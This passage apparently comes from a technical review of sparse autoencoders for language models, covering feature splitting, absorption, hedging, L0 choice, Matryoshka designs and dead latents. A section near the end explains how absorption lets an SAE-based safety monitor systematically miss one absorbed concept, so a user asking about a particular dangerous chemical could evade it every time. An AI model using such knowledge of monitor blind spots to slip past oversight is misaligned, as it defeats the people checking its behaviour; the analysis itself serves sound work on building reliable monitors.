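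Decoder geometry may help predict which latents are easy to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a latent needs a smaller push to change refusal behaviour if many other decoder directions lie close to its own. Steering along one direction also moves the activation along similar ones. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 5 units along one latent's direction adds 3 along its neighbour's. If the neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up, and easy steering is then stronger evidence about the group than about the labelled latent.

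### How far the results can be compared

These studies agree that many latents have real effects, and that neither a plausible name nor a close geometric match reliably shows which ones do. A geometric match still gives some information. Among the latents that fired in Bal's good SAE, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of ablation specificity. The correlation was only 0.47 in the poor SAE, where a check was most needed.

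The rates themselves measure different things.

| Study | How the researchers chose latents | What they changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bal | Best match to a known feature | The latent's value | Firing and the feature's output |
| Ma and colleagues | Stronger firing on reasoning text | The input text | Firing |
| Cho and colleagues | Decoder direction close to one token's vector | The latent's value | That token's logit |
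| Hoang and colleagues | Frequent firing on a task, or a mask trained to edit facts | The latent's value | Task accuracy and all logits |
| Wang and colleagues | Random choice among latents with descriptions | The latent's value | Ratings of the generated text |

Bal's two in 22 is a share of features, Cho and colleagues' 178 in 208 is a share of layer conditions, and Ma and colleagues' 45–90% is a share of latents that had already passed a selection, so averaging them would be meaningless. The selection also affects what each study can find, because latents that point towards a token are more likely to affect that token than latents chosen only for their firing. None of the five studies ablated a random sample of a dictionary's latents and measured the effect on the model's whole output, so they don't show what share of latents a model uses.

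## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several latents

Feature splitting happens when one latent tracks a concept in a small dictionary, but several latents each cover some of its cases in a larger dictionary trained on the same model. Larger dictionaries often contain such groups, so even if ablating one latent has little effect, the model may still use the concept, because other latents may carry it.

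Bricken and colleagues followed one concept, base64, through three dictionaries for their one-layer transformer. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Dictionary size | Latents for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | One, which seems to fire on every token of base64 text |
| 4,096 | Three: mainly letters, mainly digits, and strings that decode to ordinary text |
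| 16,384 | Many more |

The split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token hardly ever follows another. Accordingly, the digits latent promotes digits as the next token much less than the letters latent does.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. Splitting would then just show the same features at higher resolution. But they also saw latents from one dictionary both split and merge to form the latents of the next, so the pattern is not a simple tree.

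### Why the loss favours splitting

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents among features. If feature i appears on a share p_i of tokens and gets n_i latents, the total loss is

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

For a feature that is either absent or present at strength 1, one latent cuts the loss L from 1 to λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty. Further latents don't reduce it any more. If all features were like this, a larger dictionary would only add latents for rarer features.

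Splitting lowers an SAE's loss when a feature varies in more than one dimension. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point. The point halfway between up and right requires two latents with values of 0.71 each, so the L1 penalty is 1.41λ. A latent pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to λ. With λ = 0.1, going from four evenly spaced latents to eight lowers the average penalty by about 0.022. If the circle feature appears on a tenth of tokens, the four extra latents lower the average loss over all tokens by 0.0022. Using them instead for four on-or-off features that each appear on one token in 2,000 would lower it by only 0.0018, so the SAE achieves a lower loss by using more latents for the circle and missing the rare features.

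In an extreme simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only three million features, because most of the other latents represented a single common feature. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their toy features also varied in strength, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping.

Sparsity also favours latents that stand for combinations of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary splits "blue" over three latents, even if the model handles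 colour and shape separately.

### Counting splits

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measures splitting with k-sparse probing, which classifies text using only k latents. The concepts it tests are the first letters of words.

1. Fit a classifier on all latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. Keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary linear probe on them.
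3. Record the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
4. Raise k by one and repeat, counting a split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, F1 for "starts with L" jumped from k = 1 to k = 2, because one latent fires on lowercase "l" and another on uppercase "L". F1 for "starts with N" stayed roughly flat. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries.

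If four latents each cover a different quarter of the cases without false alarms, F1 rises from 0.40 with one latent to 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00 as the others are added, so the test finds all four. It does worse on finer splits. With 50 equal pieces, the gain falls below 0.03 at the ninth latent, so the count stops at eight latents, which together cover only 16% of cases. A low count can therefore mean either that one latent is enough or that the concept is split into very small pieces, but F1 is high in the first case and low in the second.

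### Real categories and arbitrary cuts

Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split between "l" and "L" a problem, since both latents are easy to find and either grouping could be useful. The split follows a distinction that exists outside the dictionary. Temperature has no such boundary between 14 and 15 degrees, so if a dictionary divides temperature into ranges, the edges are arbitrary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B for temperatures, years, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly too, which is evidence that later layers use the curve. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

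- Compact capture: a small, fixed group of latents serves as coordinates for the whole shape.
- Shattering: different latents cover separate patches, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many latents cover overlapping patches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

The SAEs they trained on layer 19, using five designs, mostly showed dilution. For years, some latents fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. For temperature, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team works, shows a latent labelled for cold weather firing at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Each label correctly describes its part of the curve, but not temperature as a whole.

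Dividing a curve into separate latents can reflect real categories. The days of the week, for example, form a loop but are seven distinct categories. Steering with a single latent still works poorly on a curve, because pushing the activation in a straight line moves it off the curve, much as in the earlier disc example.

The latents that belong to one shape are hard to find because latents for neighbouring patches need not point in similar directions. In tests on colours, days and temperature, grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions failed to recover the groups. Grouping them by whether they tend to fire together or separately did better. Bhalla and colleagues call this regrouping a workaround, and Goodfire has since developed block-sparse featurizers, which learn whole groups of directions during training.

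### Is there one correct set of units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent is novel if adding it improves the reconstruction, because it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and it can replace its counterparts there instead of being added to them.

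In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts is only about 0.3. So some of a small dictionary's errors come from missing information, which splitting alone cannot explain.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. With 2,304 meta-latents, about four active for each direction, it explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 decoder directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the meta-latents that made up a latent picked out the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

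This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. The remaining 45% of the variance could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The decomposition also doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

There is clearer evidence that the latents an SAE learns are not unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

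Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Across nine training runs with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Some unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A clear label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same latent.

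### Replies from repeatability and grain

One reply is that the unstable latents matter least. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a latent as recurring if another run had any decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more. By this looser standard, 52% of latents recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower firing rates. This is reassuring about performance on the average token, but less so for a monitor, because its target may be rare.

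Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs span similar regions of activation space. If many features lie in one plane, each run can learn different axes for that plane. In their synthetic test, 20 of 100 features lay in a shared plane. Latents for these features recurred in about a quarter of runs, while latents for the other 80 recurred almost always. So a latent may fail to recur even though the model represents real features in that region, and in that case it is better to compare groups of latents than individual ones.

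Other researchers treat consistency as a goal. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the average similarity between best-matched decoder directions from separate runs, and reaches about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose less than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 could come from 70% of latents matching at 0.95 and 30% at 0.45.

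More training data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the SAE's squared weights. In Pythia 70M, the share of working latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still worked in the dictionary they used for steering, and they suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

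Finding the same feature across seeds is useful evidence that it isn't an accident of training, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. In the earlier example with a causal variable a and its near-copy b, dictionaries trained with different seeds could all learn b.

Another reply is that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be true. "Blue" and "blue square" both correctly describe a blue square, just as "base64" and "digits in base64" can both describe one token. They can still differ in faithfulness. If a later layer reads only colour, "blue" describes the variable that layer uses, while a latent for blue squares covers only some blue inputs. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. This answers the demand for a unique dictionary, but anyone making a claim about a latent then has to say at what level of detail it holds.

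### Testing the group

Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and raises the log odds of a refusal by 2. Four latents represent it, each firing on a different 250 of the 1,000. Each also fires by mistake on a different 90 of the other 9,000 inputs.

| | One latent | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of ablation when the concept is present | −0.5 | −2 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1.00 |
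| False alarms | 90 | 360 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Tested alone, each latent looks like a weak cause, and a detector built on it misses three quarters of the cases. Measuring the ablation only where the latent fires would show the full effect of −2. This remedy fails under dilution, where all four latents fire every time and each supplies a quarter of the signal. If half the signal is enough for a refusal, ablating any one latent changes nothing.

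In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing single latents throughout the image lowered an aircraft classifier's score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average, compared with almost no drop for random latents, and did not substantially change its decisions. The study suggests that the evidence may be spread over several latents, but ablating latents one at a time can't rule out that the classifier hardly uses them.

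A better procedure treats the group as the unit:

1. Choose the group on one set of examples, using k-sparse probing or patterns of joint firing, and then fix its membership.
2. Subtract the contributions of all its members together, and compare the effect with that of control groups of similar size and activity.
3. On new examples, measure how many cases activate at least one member, both overall and for each subtype of the concept.
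4. Repeat the whole procedure on a dictionary trained from another seed.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies similar rules to a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. The combined contribution of each tested group of latents must have 0.8 to 1.25 times the energy of its control groups. Because individual latents don't replicate, the study repeats the ablations on two more seeds. A positive result shows only that the group matters more than random latents of similar energy, not that the network computes the physical quantity in the group's label.

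The examples used to measure a group's recall must come from labels that don't depend on the latents. If researchers collect only texts on which some latent in the group fires, recall will be perfect by construction, and they will miss the cases where a more specific latent outside the group fires instead.

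## Feature absorption: a latent that fails to fire on its own concept

A latent for a general concept sometimes fails to fire on particular cases of it because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. In their main example, a latent that fires on most words starting with S does not fire on "short", which has its own latent.

Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split, such as the one between "l" and "L", because the general latent still appears to cover the whole concept and the latent that fires in its place has a label for something else.

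### Why the loss rewards absorption

Absorption typically arises from a hierarchy, where a specific concept always implies a general one, as "short" implies "starts with S". Let the unit vector p be the direction for the general concept, and let c, which is orthogonal to p, be the direction for the specific one. The activation is p when only the general concept is present and p + c when the specific one is too. Two different pairs of latents reconstruct both activations exactly.

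| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder rows (general, specific) | p, c | p − c, √2 c |
| Decoder directions (general, specific) | p, c | p, (p + c)/√2 |
| Latent values on p | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Latent values on p + c | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| L0 on p + c | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost on p + c | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

In the absorbing pair, the specific latent's decoder direction includes both p and c, so the general latent would be redundant in the specific case. The −c in the general latent's encoder row keeps it from firing there, since (p − c) · (p + c) = 0.

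Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity cost falls steadily as a parameter δ moves from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). Their proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than one, which exaggerates the saving. With directions of length one, the cost on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

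The two pairs score the same on any reconstruction metric because they produce the same x̂. In a TopK or BatchTopK dictionary, absorption can improve the score because it frees a slot for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small BatchTopK SAE without an L1 penalty.

In the same paper, an SAE trained on four synthetic features recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire on inputs that contained both. The general feature appeared on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of the inputs where its feature was present.

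Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent activated at 1.00 on the general feature alone but only at 0.22 when the general and specific features were both present at strength 1. If the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the latent shut off completely. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the general feature in both cases. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present, so a milder form of absorption doesn't need a strict hierarchy.

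### The missing "short"

First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is always known and every word implies its first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to classify, and recorded the activation on that word. No Gemma Scope dictionary had latents that identified first letters as well as linear probes did. Latents from very sparse dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall.

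In one layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the main latent for words starting with S was latent 6,510, which had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but latent 1,085, which responds to variants of that word, did. The decoder direction of latent 1,085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1,085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

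Ablation showed that the model used this contribution. Ablating latent 1,085 lowered the correct letter's logit, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1,085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. Gemma was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had encoded in a latent for "short". An analyst who ablated only latent 6,510 on this word would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter here.

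### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe to detect the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse splitting test, so that an ordinary split doesn't count as absorption.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
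4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on the model's spelling, using integrated gradients.
5. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern by layer. It varied greatly between letters and between SAEs. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

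The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the concept together. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for SAEBench. They calculate how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of ablating it. If the main latents contribute 1 unit on a word and the absorbing latents contribute 3, the word's score is 3/4. This method works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption, but it does not test whether the model uses the contribution, as ablation did. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

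On the revised measure, absorption got worse in nearly every design as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The exception was the Matryoshka design, where it got only slightly worse. Absorption was less severe at higher L0.

Most of this evidence comes from spelling tasks. Even *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy, uses the first-letter test. The derivation applies to any hierarchy, but absorption rates for first letters may not predict the rates for concepts such as fraud or medical advice well.

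*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for cases where a general latent replaces several specific ones, as when one latent for fruit replaces latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k specific concepts are active at once, and each adds a part of size α to the shared direction. Separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of kλ and leave no error, while one shared latent incurs a penalty of λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared latent therefore has the lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the threshold *HiPACE* gives. With two concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The shared latent would still work as a detector for fruit but not for apples.

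### Feature hedging

Making a dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes its latents to mix in parts of correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features. The reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes the mixing.

In one of their toy cases, the activation is p on 30% of inputs, p + c on 10% and zero otherwise, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent's encoder and decoder directions both equal p, the reconstruction misses c on 10% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.100. Tilting both directions towards c, to about 0.96p + 0.29c, makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the activation is p but much better when it is p + c, and the error falls to 0.070. The best single latent for reconstruction therefore represents neither feature correctly.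 If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of the second feature.

To detect hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained on the same text without the additions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In a separate test, they added one latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

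### Dictionaries with the wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 synthetic features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but when the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

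The low-L0 result follows from the loss. When only five latents can fire, a correct dictionary has to leave out about six active features, while a mixed one can represent parts of them. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity.

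SAEs whose L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 started too low and was raised to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions as a guide, because it rises when latents share parts of the same features. In the dictionaries they trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The evidence that these are too sparse is reasonable but indirect, since the similarity curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range. The right L0 may also differ between latents, since at an L0 of 750 some seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

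| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Too few latents in the dictionary | Too few latents active at once |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation | Any correlation |
| Result | General latent misses specific cases | Latents mix features | Latents mix features |
| What helps | Narrower dictionary or higher L0 | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |

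A higher L0 helps with two of the three problems, but Karvonen and colleagues found that people often find sparser dictionaries easier to interpret. They recommend an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise across their tests, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest a higher L0.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and also from the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the errors from all five reconstructions. General concepts tend to end up among the first latents because they help reconstruct more inputs.

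Suppose the general latent in the earlier example is in the inner dictionary and the specific one is only in the outer dictionary. If the general latent fires on p + c, the inner dictionary can produce p, leaving a squared error of 1. If the specific latent has absorbed the case, the inner dictionary produces nothing and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty at both levels and λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by only about 0.16, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

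On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" in a larger ordinary dictionary but kept firing on it in a Matryoshka one.

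Explained variance was 70%, against 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. Hedging is a more serious drawback, and it arises because the inner dictionaries are narrow. In the one-latent example above, an inner dictionary with one latent would learn the tilted direction rather than p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe the design as trading absorption for hedging.

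They also proposed giving the inner reconstructions less weight as a compromise. Hedging adds a positive component of c to the general latent's encoder and absorption adds a negative one, so the right weight can make the two cancel. In a toy model with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best one left slight hedging of the most common feature and slight absorption of the rarest.

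On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each level about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved on both the ordinary design and the standard Matryoshka design in sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of separating concepts, while keeping absorption low. The improvement on the concept-separation test is weak evidence, because Chanin's later audit of SAEBench found that test unreliable.

Matryoshka SAEs have their clearest advantage at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that dictionaries should have an L0 near 200, part of the Matryoshka advantage may come from comparing designs when all of them are too sparse. Even with the Matryoshka design, useful features may not recur across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka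 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

Other designs change how the encoder chooses latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), such an encoder captures hierarchical structure in synthetic data that ordinary SAEs miss. But matching pursuit alone would not prevent absorption in the two-vector example. If the dictionary contained the absorbing latent, matching pursuit would pick it first on p + c, because its dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the general latent. Subtracting its contribution would then leave nothing for the general latent to reconstruct.

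### Absorption as a description of a hierarchy

One could argue that absorption isn't an error. The word "short" always starts with S, so a second latent for the first letter adds nothing. The reconstruction loses no information, and a reader who knows the hierarchy can fill in the general concept. Chanin and colleagues suggest using absorption to discover hierarchies, since it leaves a recognisable pattern: the general latent's encoder row contains a negative part of the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder direction contains a positive part of the general one.

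This is a fair defence of the dictionary as a whole, but not of the general latent's label. An accurate label would be "starts with S, except for 'short'", plus any other exceptions. These exceptions depend on the dictionary's width and sparsity, although the model stays the same. The activation on "short" also contains the "starts with S" direction, and the ablations show that Gemma uses it. Latent 6,510 is therefore not faithful on this word, even though its decoder direction is right.

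### Misses that average recall hides

Suppose a monitor uses a latent for dangerous chemicals, and one chemical, which has its own latent, accounts for 10% of the relevant conversations. If absorption is complete and the general latent works perfectly otherwise, the monitor's recall is 90%. A monitor that missed a random 10% of relevant conversations would have the same recall. But someone who asked about the absorbed chemical ten times would escape the first monitor every time, while their chance of escaping the second all ten times would be one in ten billion if its misses were independent.

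Recall also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. It would be 99% if the absorbed chemical made up 1% of test cases, but would fall to 50% if that chemical later made up half of the real cases, even with the same model and dictionary. Measuring recall separately for each chemical would show that the latent misses this one.

The usual ways of checking a latent's label are unlikely to reveal absorption. The passages on which a latent fires most strongly can't show where it wrongly fails to fire. Interpretability tests do include passages on which the latent doesn't fire, but SAEBench uses only ten random passages per latent, which will rarely include the absorbed case.

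A more direct search compares the latent with a probe, as in the spelling experiments. Researchers can collect the inputs where the probe detects the concept but the latent doesn't fire, then check which other latents fire on them and contribute along the probe's direction. If the same specific latent keeps appearing, absorption is a likely explanation. If none does, the latent may fail to fire for a reason unrelated to hierarchy, such as the opposite-facing features in Bal's toy network. The search can only find cases in the labelled data, so it would miss a failure on a chemical that nobody thought to include.

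## Dead latents and dense latents

A dead latent never or almost never fires, while a dense latent fires on a large share of all tokens. Researchers have tried training methods to eliminate both, with more success for dead latents, but a low or high firing rate doesn't always mean that something is wrong.

### Why latents die

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same window. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

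A latent that stops firing rarely recovers, because training no longer changes its weights. Write w_i for its encoder row, d_i for its decoder direction, a_i for the number that the function f turns into its value z_i, and ε for the reconstruction error. For one activation x, the gradients of the squared error are

∂L/∂d_i = −2 z_i ε

∂L/∂w_i = −2 (d_i · ε) f′(a_i) x

When a ReLU latent is inactive, z_i and f′(a_i) are both zero, so both gradients vanish. The same is true of any latent outside the top k in a TopK dictionary. A latent that is inactive on all the training text stays as it is unless a change elsewhere in the SAE makes it fire again.

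Resampling reinitializes dead latents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a procedure that picks a random activation for each dead latent and computes the SAE's current error on it. The procedure then points the latent's decoder direction along that error, sets the encoder row to a tenth of the same vector and resets the bias to zero. Afterwards, the latent tends to fire on activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

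Tied initialisation, which Gemma Scope 2 also uses, keeps some latents from dying by starting each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. Without it, a new latent would fire on one pattern and add an unrelated one to the reconstruction, and training would probably reduce the error by silencing the latent.

Gao and colleagues combined tied initialisation with an auxiliary loss. At each step, the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct the error that the working latents leave behind:

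Total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Here ε̂ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. Training them to reconstruct it gives them a gradient again and adds about 10% to the computation. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 2 million latents, up to 90% died without either remedy. With both, only 7% were dead in the GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million. However, if the auxiliary step also uses ReLU, a latent whose a_i is negative still gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) fixes this with a function that lets a little of the negative value through.

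Dead latents are now mostly a solved problem in dictionaries of ordinary size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports almost no dead latents in dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Qwen3-8B, while 61–83% died, depending on the layer, in standard SAEs trained without the auxiliary loss. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which trained SAEs on text embeddings, the loss cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% with 64 active latents. The problem remains in very sparse dictionaries. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs.

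A low dead rate shows that the latents fire, which is a long way from showing that they represent anything the model uses.

### Dead, or waiting for a rare event

Some of the "dead" latents in *SynthSAEBench* did fire occasionally, but far too rarely for the window to detect. A working latent for a rare event would look the same. If an event occurs independently on one token in 10 million, a window of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no occurrence, in which case even a perfect latent for the event would count as dead. If the event is ten times rarer, the chance is 90%. The only way to tell such a latent from a dead one is to run it on text that contains the event.

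This also matters during training, because the remedies for dead latents act on every latent that did not fire within the window. Gao and colleagues note that latents firing about once in 10 million tokens receive updates from the auxiliary loss, so this is roughly the lowest rate at which a latent can fire without being treated as dead. Those updates could pull a rare but correct latent towards whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs badly, and resampling would overwrite it.

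More often, a rare concept never gets a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They took 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each concept appeared in the training text. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The table applies this rule to a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens. Its first row uses a size that is common for public dictionaries but that Templeton and colleagues did not test.

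| Total latents | Working latents | Frequency for an even chance | Concept at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 65,536 | About 1 in 66,000 | About 150 times too rare |
| 1 million | 1.0 million | About 1 in 1 million | About 10 times too rare |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | About 1 in 2.7 million | About 4 times too rare |
| 34 million | 12 million | About 1 in 12 million | Just common enough |

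As with splitting, the loss favours extra latents for common features over latents for rare ones. The SAE also has few examples to learn from, since the concept appears only about 50 times in 500 million training tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, in which three of four designs recovered almost only the common features, are consistent with this.

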